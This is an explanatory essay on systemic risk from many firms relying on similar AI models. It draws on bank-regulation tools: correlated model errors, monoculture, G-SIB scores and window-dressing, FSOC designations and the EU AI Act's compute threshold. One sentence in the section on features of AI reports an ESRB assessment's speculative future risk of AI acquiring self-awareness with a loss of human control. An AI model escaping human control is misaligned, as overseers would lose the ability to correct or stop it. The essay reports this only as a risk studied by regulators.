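Since bank failures are rare, economists estimate joint risk from share prices, which change every day. One measure is marginal expected shortfall, the average loss on a firm's shares on the market's worst days, usually the worst 5%:

MESᵢ = −E[rᵢ | the market's return is among its worst 5%]

Here rᵢ is the daily return on firm i's shares. To calculate marginal expected shortfall for banks from 1,000 trading days, an economist picks the 50 days on which bank shares as a group fell most. If Bank X's shares fell by 6% on average on those days, its marginal expected shortfall is 6%. If Bank X also makes up a quarter of the group's market value, it accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the group's average loss. The banks' contributions add up to the whole loss, so economists can use the measure to divide a joint loss among firms. A bank whose shares swing just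 as much, but on different days, has a lower marginal expected shortfall.

The method needs years of prices that include some bad days, and its accuracy is limited by how well investors foresee trouble. An AI model has no such price. Shares in the company that makes it reflect the company's expected profits, which may have little to do with what lenders lose when the model misjudges borrowers. The lenders' own shares would fall only after investors had noticed the mistake. AI researchers can give every model the same thousands of questions and compare the errors, which bank supervisors cannot do.

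### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They excluded right answers because good models agree on those anyway. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

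Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture. But the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and switching models gives little protection against such questions.

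Newer results are mostly similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The gap is only a rough guide, because the range for people comes from other research and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a much lower correlation of 0.12 between the error scores of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while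 a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with each other.

Developers often use several language models as judges of other models' answers, on the assumption that agreement among them is strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the same bracketed term that increases the variance in the 100-firm example. At a correlation of 0.5, those 100 firms are equivalent to about two independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges a developer adds.

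Hossain and colleagues tested judges on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. The open models in the table are small, and anyone can download them.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
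| 6 leading models and 5 open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The verdicts of the three leading models from different companies were so highly correlated that the models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Even so, their majority vote was the most accurate, so a developer who chose judges only for their independence would get worse decisions. This correlation matters more when someone treats three matching verdicts as three separate pieces of evidence.

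Correlation between pairs also doesn't measure how often all firms fail at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 firms, where each firm has a 1% chance of failing each year and the correlation between any two firms' failures is 0.5. In one group, a shared shock ruins all 100 firms about once in 200 years, and a few firms fail separately in other years. In the other group, 51 firms chosen at random fail together about once in 51 years and none fail in between, so the whole group never fails at once.

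In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 language models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen compares this gap with a known weakness in models for pricing pools of debt, which understate extreme losses if they rely on one ordinary correlation figure. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

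The format of the questions had a large effect on how often every model failed. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same set, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so a multiple-choice test can miss failures that all the models would share in ordinary use. A regulator who wanted to know how exposed the forty lenders are would learn more from their loan decisions than from a leaderboard.

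### When a better model gives worse results

A shared model can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this for firms that compete to hire the same candidates.

In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has a reviewer who ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A more accurate algorithm, which both firms could buy, ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

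| Method | Chance that Firm 1 hires her | Chance that Firm 2 hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its reviewer | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm improves its own chances by buying the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both buy it, both do worse than they did with their reviewers, because the second firm no longer assesses the candidate independently. If the first firm passes her over, an independent reviewer at the second firm picks her 70% of the time. A second firm using the same list picks her only if the list ranked her second, which happens in half of these cases. Neither firm can fix this alone, since going back to its reviewer would lower its chances further. The risk is therefore structural as well as a shared exposure.

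The loss in the example is only three percentage points, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a different hiring model that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But an average can hide great harm to some people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether monoculture causes the same people to be rejected everywhere. If twenty employers each interview a quarter of applicants and judge them independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If all twenty use one model with the same criteria, the chance is 75%.

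Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real CVs and job descriptions that 20 language models had rated. Even when each of 20 employers used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

In a second simulation, each employer had one position to fill. Employers were least likely to hire the best candidates when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when they used recent models from five companies. These models make more similar mistakes than models chosen at random, but their higher accuracy outweighed this disadvantage. The applicants who found jobs got closest to their first choice when every employer used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received many offers and could choose among them.

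### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In the trading game in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), language models herded less than finance professionals. Hansen and Lee also give a reason to be careful with that result.

In the game, an asset turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In the version where copying others is never profitable, the professionals traded the same way regardless of their signal in 19% of decisions. The models did so in 9%, always trading against the crowd. In a version where copying can be profitable, because the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, the figures were 12% for the professionals and 0% for the models.

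The models would have made more money by copying earlier trades. In one round, those trades were mostly purchases and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. If it had considered the earlier trades, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the game's currency.

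The models therefore acted independently partly by mistake, and trading firms have good reason to correct that mistake. All four models in the game date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

Hansen and Lee also made the models err together by using red signals for good news and green ones for bad news. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models did the opposite of what the signal indicated. They appear to have learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, and any model trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

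Experiments with whole markets have given mixed results:

- In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices closer to an asset's underlying value than people do. Their final portfolios were also more alike than people's.
- *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, older models were less prone to price bubbles than people.
- *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like behavioural tendencies in AI traders, which also acted on their stated beliefs more consistently than human investors do.
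- In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the researcher Sophia Kazinnik described an experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error tended to pull out too early, while language models coped well in the same conditions.

A market of AI traders can be fragile even if none of them copies another. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, but real trading systems may all read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with newer models. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and underlying value explained. For the average of what remained, the variance across N models is

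(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single model. Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010 and the single-model variance at 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. Seven models are a small sample for that conclusion, although it agrees with what Kim and Hossain found about errors.

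They then simulated a market in which the asset's underlying value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. With accurate information, prices followed the value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another test, every model received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Every trade had moved the price in the right direction with ordinary mixed commentary, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades did so with the false comments.

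This was a severe test, because every trader read the same false information in every round and no one with better information took part. It still shows why studies of herding are not enough to determine whether AI makes markets safer. The models could act alike without watching each other, and their similarity helped the market when the information was right but harmed it when the information was wrong.

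### Which features of AI raise systemic risk

The economists Cecchetti, Lumsdaine, Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano wrote a broader assessment for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee in December 2025. It is the full report behind the SUERF note on systemic risk. They matched eleven features of AI to five sources of financial systemic risk: funding that can be withdrawn before assets can be sold, common exposures, links between firms, a lack of substitutes, and debt that magnifies booms and busts.

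The economists rank the difficulty of monitoring AI as most important, followed by the small number of providers and the uniformity of models. Next are excessive trust, speed, opacity and malicious use. Last are false output, dependence on past data, untested legal status and systems too complex to explain. The difficulty of monitoring contributes to all five sources of risk, while the small number of providers and the uniformity of models contribute to four each. The economists add two features that AI might acquire in future: self-awareness with a loss of human control, and complete human reliance on AI.

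Several of these features would create a shared exposure even if the software had no faults. A court ruling on copyright could disable a model that thousands of firms use. Models trained on the same historical data may all underestimate the same rare disaster, so the firms that use them all take too much risk and discover it at the same time. People also abandon algorithms quickly after seeing them err, so one publicised mistake could make many firms close their positions at once.

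The ranking mostly reflects how many sources of risk each feature is linked to. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four, so a supervisor cannot use the ranking to decide where the largest losses would come from. They also note that monoculture is older than AI, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and buy much of their software from the same few companies. Traditional stress tests do not capture monoculture well, because they record what banks owe each other, which does not reveal a flaw in a shared model.

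### Concentrated suppliers and outages

Figures on the concentration of AI supply are rough. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate from a marketing blog that ChatGPT had more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. Neither this estimate nor the Cambridge survey's figure for the use of OpenAI models measures how much work would stop in an outage.

The variance formula can turn market shares into a measure of exposure. Suppose 100 firms each depend on one provider, and each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

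| How the firms divide among providers | Average number of firms without service | Standard deviation | Chance that at least half are without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one provider | 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 60, 20 and 20 use three providers | 1 | 6.6 | 1% |
| 10 use each of ten providers | 1 | 3.1 | about 1 in 40 million |

Two small rivals reduce the standard deviation but not the risk that most firms lose service at once, which depends on the largest provider. The table also assumes that providers fail independently, but two AI companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider could both go down when it fails.

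Outages have shown how widespread such dependence is. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, which people had to repair by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues use this outage as an example of a service without a substitute, but misdate it to 2025. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service interrupted banks, payment apps and games in several countries.

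Outages can also help measure dependence because they remove a service at a known time. Hansen and Lee cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on the tool enough to affect trading and market outcomes. A bank could measure its own dependence by switching off a model for an hour and counting the tasks that stop.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect than outages, because the service keeps running and each answer may look reasonable. A contract with a second provider protects a bank from an outage at the first, unless both depend on the same cloud. It gives much less protection against a wrong answer that both models would give. To measure that protection, the bank would have to run both models on its past loans and compare the cases each got wrong.

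## Deciding which firms or models count as systemically important

Measuring a shared exposure does not oblige anyone to reduce it, so regulators use designation, an official decision that a firm or model is important enough to the system to carry extra duties. Supervisors designate global banks by score, and American regulators have tried to judge other financial companies one at a time. Under EU law, online platforms are classified by their number of users and AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Insurance supervisors kept an international list of systemically important insurers for some years and then dropped it.

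### Scores for global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group that sets standards for banks, scores the world's largest banks every year. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories that count equally:

- size, meaning the bank's total exposures;
- cross-border activity, meaning claims and debts outside its home country;
- interconnectedness, meaning what it owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued;
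- substitutability, meaning its share of services that customers would struggle to replace, such as payments and the safekeeping of securities;
- complexity, meaning its derivatives, its trading securities and the assets that are hardest to value.

For each figure, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the 75 largest banks. They express the share in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so 3% scores 300. A bank's final score is the average of its five category scores.

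| Category | Bank's share of the sample | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 2.5% | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 4% | 400 |
| Substitutability | 3.5% | 350 |
| Complexity | 2% | 200 |
| Average | 3% | 300 |

A bank with 130 points or more joins the list and must hold extra capital. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, this surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229. It rises by half a percentage point with each further 100 points, up to 2.5%, and jumps to 3.5% at 530 points. The bank in the table has 300 points, so its surcharge is 1.5%. If it has risk-weighted assets of 400 billion euros, it needs another 6 billion euros of its owners' money.

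No bank currently has 530 points. If one reached that level, supervisors would add a higher band with a 4.5% surcharge, so that even the largest bank would always have a reason not to grow further. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the latest list on 25 November 2026. The list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the highest occupied band. BNP Paribas moved up a band, and Japan's MUFG moved down.

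Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects them to overrule the scores only in rare cases. They cannot use a bank's likelihood of failure as a reason to add it. The score estimates how much damage a failure would do, so even a very safe bank can have a high score.

### Why a costlier failure should be less likely

The surcharge is meant to reduce the likelihood of failure. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* gave the reasoning in 2015, when the United States adopted its own version of the rules. The expected loss from a bank's failure is

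EL = LGD × PD

where LGD is the damage to the system if the bank fails and PD is the probability that it fails in a given year. The aim is to give every listed bank the same expected loss as a large bank that just misses the list. Suppose the failure of the unlisted bank would cost 100 billion dollars and has a 0.3% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 300 million dollars a year. A bank whose failure would cost three times as much should then be a third as likely to fail, with a chance of 0.1%.

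To find out how much capital that takes, the Federal Reserve studied the profits and losses of the 50 largest US banking companies from 1987 to 2014. On its estimate, each extra percentage point of capital cuts the probability of failure by about 37%. The surcharge k, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is then

k = 2.18 × ln(LGD of the listed bank / LGD of the unlisted bank)

For a failure three times as costly, k is 2.18 × ln 3, or 2.4%. For a failure twice as costly it is 1.5%.

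The Federal Reserve used the scores as estimates of LGD, so it had to choose a score for the unlisted bank. Eight American banks had 146 points or more, and the next highest had 51. Any cutoff in that gap produces the same list of eight, but the surcharges depend heavily on the cutoff. The formula gives JPMorgan Chase, which had 473 points at the time, a surcharge of 2.8% if the cutoff is 130 and 4.9% if it is 51. The Federal Reserve chose 130, which matched the international standard. It acknowledged that the failure of a bank below the cutoff could still harm the financial system.

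The Federal Reserve also admitted that the damage from a bank's failure probably grows faster than its score, which would make the surcharges too low. Government rescues had kept some losses out of the historical record, while newer rules should make future losses smaller. It could not measure either effect and assumed they roughly cancelled out.

### How banks lower their scores

Most of the figures behind the score describe a bank on the last day of its financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days. Supervisors call this window-dressing. Suppose a bank has 332 points and holds 6% of all the derivatives in the sample. Derivatives make up one-fifteenth of the score, so they contribute 40 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a tenth in late December and other banks do not, its score falls to about 328. That moves it down a band and cuts its surcharge from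 2% to 1.5%. With risk-weighted assets of 400 billion euros, it needs 2 billion euros less capital, and it can rebuild its derivatives in January.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, looked for this behaviour in 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. Markets are quiet around Christmas, so a dip in December proves little. They therefore compared banks close to the edge of a band, which had the most to gain, with banks further away. Before the surcharges took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved broadly alike. Afterwards, the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more.

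They attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the scoring rules. That half has a face value of 30 trillion euros, about 5% of the world total. Face value is the amount used to calculate payments, and the money at risk is much smaller. Their evidence was weaker for repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. They also cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 EU banks obtained lower requirements and three stayed off the list.

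Pliszka and Schlam of the Bundesbank found that listed banks cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year (abstract reproduced by the blogger himaginary, 2025). *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, by the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, disputes the evidence. But a general year-end lull would not explain why banks near a score threshold behave differently from the rest, so the evidence of window dressing is fairly strong for derivatives.

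Averages over many days are harder to manipulate than a figure from a single day. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final measures against window-dressing in October and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method. In the United States, a Federal Reserve proposal in the Federal Register would average some of the figures and reduce the jumps between bands.

Scoring banks by their share of the total has another weakness. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change, although the system might be much more fragile. American banks also get a score on a fixed scale, which avoids this problem but can rise just because the bank grows along with the economy. If both grow by 5% a year, the bank's fixed-scale score rises by 71% in eleven years, although its size relative to the economy stays the same.

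The Federal Reserve recognised this in 2015 and promised to review the scale periodically but, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), did not do so until 2026. The proposal would tie the scale to GDP and, as Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports, lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rule soon.

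Substitutability has been the hardest category to score. An earlier version of the Basel Committee's rules gives the example of an imaginary bank that holds 20% of the sample's securities in custody. The bank scores 837 points in this category, which would give it a final score of 350. But the Committee had capped the category score at 500 because it had decided that the category affected the results more than it intended. The cap lowers the bank's final score to 283 and its surcharge from 2% to 1.5%. It therefore helps most the banks that customers would find hardest to replace. The Committee has said that it wants a better method so that it can remove the cap.

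### Judging companies one at a time

An insurer or a finance company can also bring down others, as AIG nearly did in 2008. In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree. The Council designated four companies, and all four later left the list.

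| Company | Designated | Left the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had cut its assets by more than half |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital was the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric. Arnold & Porter's *Recent Releases on Systemic Risk* (2015) records that the Federal Reserve ordered it to meet stricter standards in July 2015, two years after it was designated. By then General Electric was already selling most of the business, and the Council released GE Capital from designation less than a year later. One purpose of such a list is to make companies less important to the system, and this is the clearest case of a company becoming less important after designation,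 although General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell.

MetLife, a large life insurer, sued. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled its designation for these reasons:

- In its 2012 guidance, the Council had undertaken to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and asked only what would follow, and it did not admit that it had changed its approach.
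- The Council had added up how much other firms had at stake with MetLife. It had not estimated how much they would actually lose, or shown that the losses could seriously damage the economy.
- The Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

The judge made a fairly narrow point about vulnerability, that an agency may not depart from its own guidance without saying so. She did not find that MetLife was safe. The Basel Committee also ignores the likelihood of failure, but it does so openly. The judge's point about losses is more fundamental, because total exposures alone cannot show whether a failure would be a disaster. At Continental Illinois, for example, the number of other banks in danger depended on how much creditors would recover.

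The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, after a change of administration. In December 2019 the Council wrote much of the ruling into new guidance. Under the guidance, the Council would first look for risky activities and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a company only if that failed, and only after assessing how likely the company was to fall into financial distress and whether the benefits of designation would justify the costs.

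In November 2023, under another administration, the Council removed those conditions. Supporters of the change argued that the 2019 steps could take years and that nobody can reliably estimate the benefit of preventing a crisis that has not happened. Opponents feared unpredictable decisions and costs without proven benefits. The Council had not used its new freedom when the administration changed again in January 2025. That December, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Council, called for it to give more weight to economic growth and regulatory burden. The Council still has its legal power in 2026, but Bessent seems unlikely to favour using it.

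It could not easily use that power on an AI developer in any case. The law covers only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. Selling the same model to every bank in the country would not make a developer qualify.

### Regulating activities instead of firms

In July 2013 the FSB published a list of nine insurers that mattered to the global financial system, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. Insurance supervisors soon began to doubt that a list was the right tool. Most insurance customers cannot withdraw their money in a day, and those with home insurance can claim only after a loss, so an ordinary insurer is much less exposed to a run than a bank.

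Insurers can still harm the financial system together. Suppose 100 insurers each hold 1% of the same risky bonds, and all let customers cash in their policies at short notice. None would be large enough to be listed as systemically important. But if interest rates jump and customers of all 100 ask for their money, the insurers have to sell the same bonds in the same weeks. British life insurers were in much the same position in 2001, when they might all have had to sell shares. A surcharge on the nine largest insurers would not stop the smaller ones from selling.

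In November 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for the industry, adopted a different approach called the Holistic Framework. Supervisors watch the whole sector for activities that could cause trouble, such as reliance on funding that can be withdrawn quickly, and can act on any insurer that engages in them. They also collect data on the largest insurers each year. The Financial Stability Board suspended its list of systemically important insurers at the same time and discontinued it in December 2022.

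The change had two drawbacks. AIG nearly failed in 2008 because it had guaranteed mortgage securities and had also lent out its insurers' bonds for cash, which it invested in mortgages. A regulator of either activity alone would have seen only part of the danger to the firm. Rules for an activity also need an authority with power over everyone who engages in it. In the United States, the Oversight Council can only recommend such rules to other regulators, who may decline.

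Supervisors still name some insurers. Alongside its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), the FSB announced its support for the Holistic Framework and a list of insurers subject to standards for planning their resolution, the orderly winding-up of a failing firm. Using both approaches makes sense because many firms can share an activity, but a resolution plan has to be about a particular firm.

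The same choice exists for AI. A rule for an activity would suit the forty lenders that share an old model. A financial regulator could require every lender that uses software to decide on loans to test it on the lender's own past loans, including those from bad years. The rule would apply whichever model a lender used, so nobody would have to decide whether the model was important. But it would do nothing about a developer whose new model could help someone build a biological weapon, because that harm does not depend on any regulated activity.

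### Thresholds for platforms and AI models

The Digital Services Act uses the number of users to decide which services have duties on systemic risk. The threshold is 45 million a month, about a tenth of the EU's population. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how far a false story could spread, but it can be hard to determine. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that only about 31 million people a month counted as users of the part of its site that the law covers, where outside companies sell their goods. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors because Zalando could not show which of them had seen those goods. The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025.

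The AI Act counts computation. Its presumption of high-impact capabilities, in Article 51, applies above 10²⁵ training operations. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it.

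The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. Hacker and colleagues think this argument could succeed for a model that is among the most advanced but has nearly perfect safeguards, because they read the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk under Article 3(65).

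The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are the model's number of parameters, the data and computation used to train it, its kinds of input and output, its performance on tests (including autonomy and access to tools), and its numbers of business users and end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The table compares these criteria with the score for global banks.

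| Question | Global banks | AI models (Annex XIII) |
|---|---|---|
| How large is it? | Total exposures | Parameters, data and computation |
| How many others use it? | Payments, custody and trading | Business users and end-users |
| How is it linked to others? | Debts to and from other financial firms | No criterion |
| How hard is it to replace? | Its share of services such as payments and custody | No criterion |
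| How hard is it to understand or control? | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Kinds of input and output, autonomy and tools |

The bank score uses market shares as a rough estimate of replaceability, while the AI Act does not address it. The number of customers doesn't show how replaceable a model is. A model with 10,000 business customers could be one of six that do the same job equally well, or the only one that runs on the equipment those customers own.

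### What training computation leaves out

Computation is an input to training, and a model that hardly anyone uses can still require a lot of it. Suppose one model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and is used by 200 research laboratories, all of which could switch to another within a day. A second model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, makes 30% of a country's loan decisions and would take six months to replace. The Act presumes that the first has high-impact capabilities but makes no such presumption about the second, though a bank supervisor would worry far more about the second. Hacker and colleagues also criticise the threshold for capturing models that matter little and missing ones that matter more. They add that faster progress in efficiency and in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had cast doubt on the threshold before regulators had properly begun to use it.

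The Commission might not be able to designate the second model. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and "impact" might seem to cover an old model with many users. Hacker and colleagues read it more narrowly, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to advanced capabilities.

Computation also becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the EU's line. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each answer, which does not add to the training total. The AI threshold is still probably harder to evade with a temporary change than the bank threshold, because a bank can undo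 its December cuts in January, while a developer has to accept a smaller training run for good. But ordinary technical progress probably makes the AI threshold outdated more easily.

### Choosing whom to regulate

The best argument for a computation threshold is that everyone can apply it early. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take and can plan safety tests while the model is still in training. The numbers of customers and substitutes become known only after release, which is too late for some dangers. A list based on user numbers would leave out a dangerous model on its first day, even though one customer is enough to misuse it for a biological weapon.

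A clear threshold also protects regulators from having to defend case-by-case judgements. The Oversight Council spent years on individual companies, lost in court because of its reasoning, and then reversed its method twice as administrations changed. The Commission would need the same kind of judgement to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider could challenge its decision. EU courts apply different law, but the MetLife case suggests that the Commission should be ready to explain any change of method and to estimate actual harm instead of counting customers.

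Hacker and colleagues would keep a clear threshold but remove it from the definition of the risk. They suggest that, besides computation, the threshold could depend on test results, release date or company size. Bank regulators already separate the definition from the threshold. The Basel Committee treats systemic importance as the damage a bank's failure would do, and 130 points as the level at which extra duties begin, so a bank with 129 points need not be considered harmless.

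The separation would also make it easier to decide how to change the threshold. The Commission can amend it without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the figure was already under scrutiny. But the Act supports moving it in either direction. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers build larger ones. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it should fall as that ability takes less computation to produce. The two American bank scores differ in a similar way, since one compares a bank with its rivals and the other uses a fixed scale. The fixed scale went eleven years without a revision, so the power to change a number does not ensure that anyone will revise it. Setting a fixed date to review the threshold and publishing the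 evidence used would help.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a reasonable test for deciding which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, as long as officials can add models that used less but score well in tests. It doesn't measure how much the economy depends on a provider. In finance, governments and regulators have begun to designate suppliers on that basis. British ministers decide which suppliers are "critical third parties", and must consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier and how essential its services are. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology suppliers to financial firms, also requires regulators to consider how hard a supplier is to replace.

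These tests could cover the company behind the forty lenders' old model, regardless of the resources used to train it. Regulators would first need each lender to report which model it uses, for which decisions, and how long switching to another would take. Forty small lenders might still be too few to justify designating the company, in which case a rule for every lender that uses such software would work better.

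## Preparing for the failure of a provider too important to lose

Designating a firm does not keep its services running if it fails, so since 2008 regulators have put the most important banks through stress tests and made them prepare for resolution. Before then, a government facing the sudden failure of a large bank usually had no plan and had to choose between a rescue and an ordinary bankruptcy.

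### Rescues in 1984 and 2008

Continental Illinois had bought about $1 billion of loans, mostly to oil and gas companies, from a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy reached Continental's foreign lenders, who withdrew billions of dollars within days. The FDIC normally insured deposits only up to $100,000, but it promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and creditors. The FDIC and a group of other banks also put in $2 billion of capital. In July the FDIC took over the worst loans and 80% of the bank, and removed the top managers. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

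That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest of them fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered that the country now had a new kind of bank, one too big to fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that shares in the eleven banks rose after the testimony.

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns by taking on most of the risk of $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. Many lenders expected a similar rescue of Lehman Brothers, which was larger. But officials found no buyer and provided no money, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with debts of more than $600 billion. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company.

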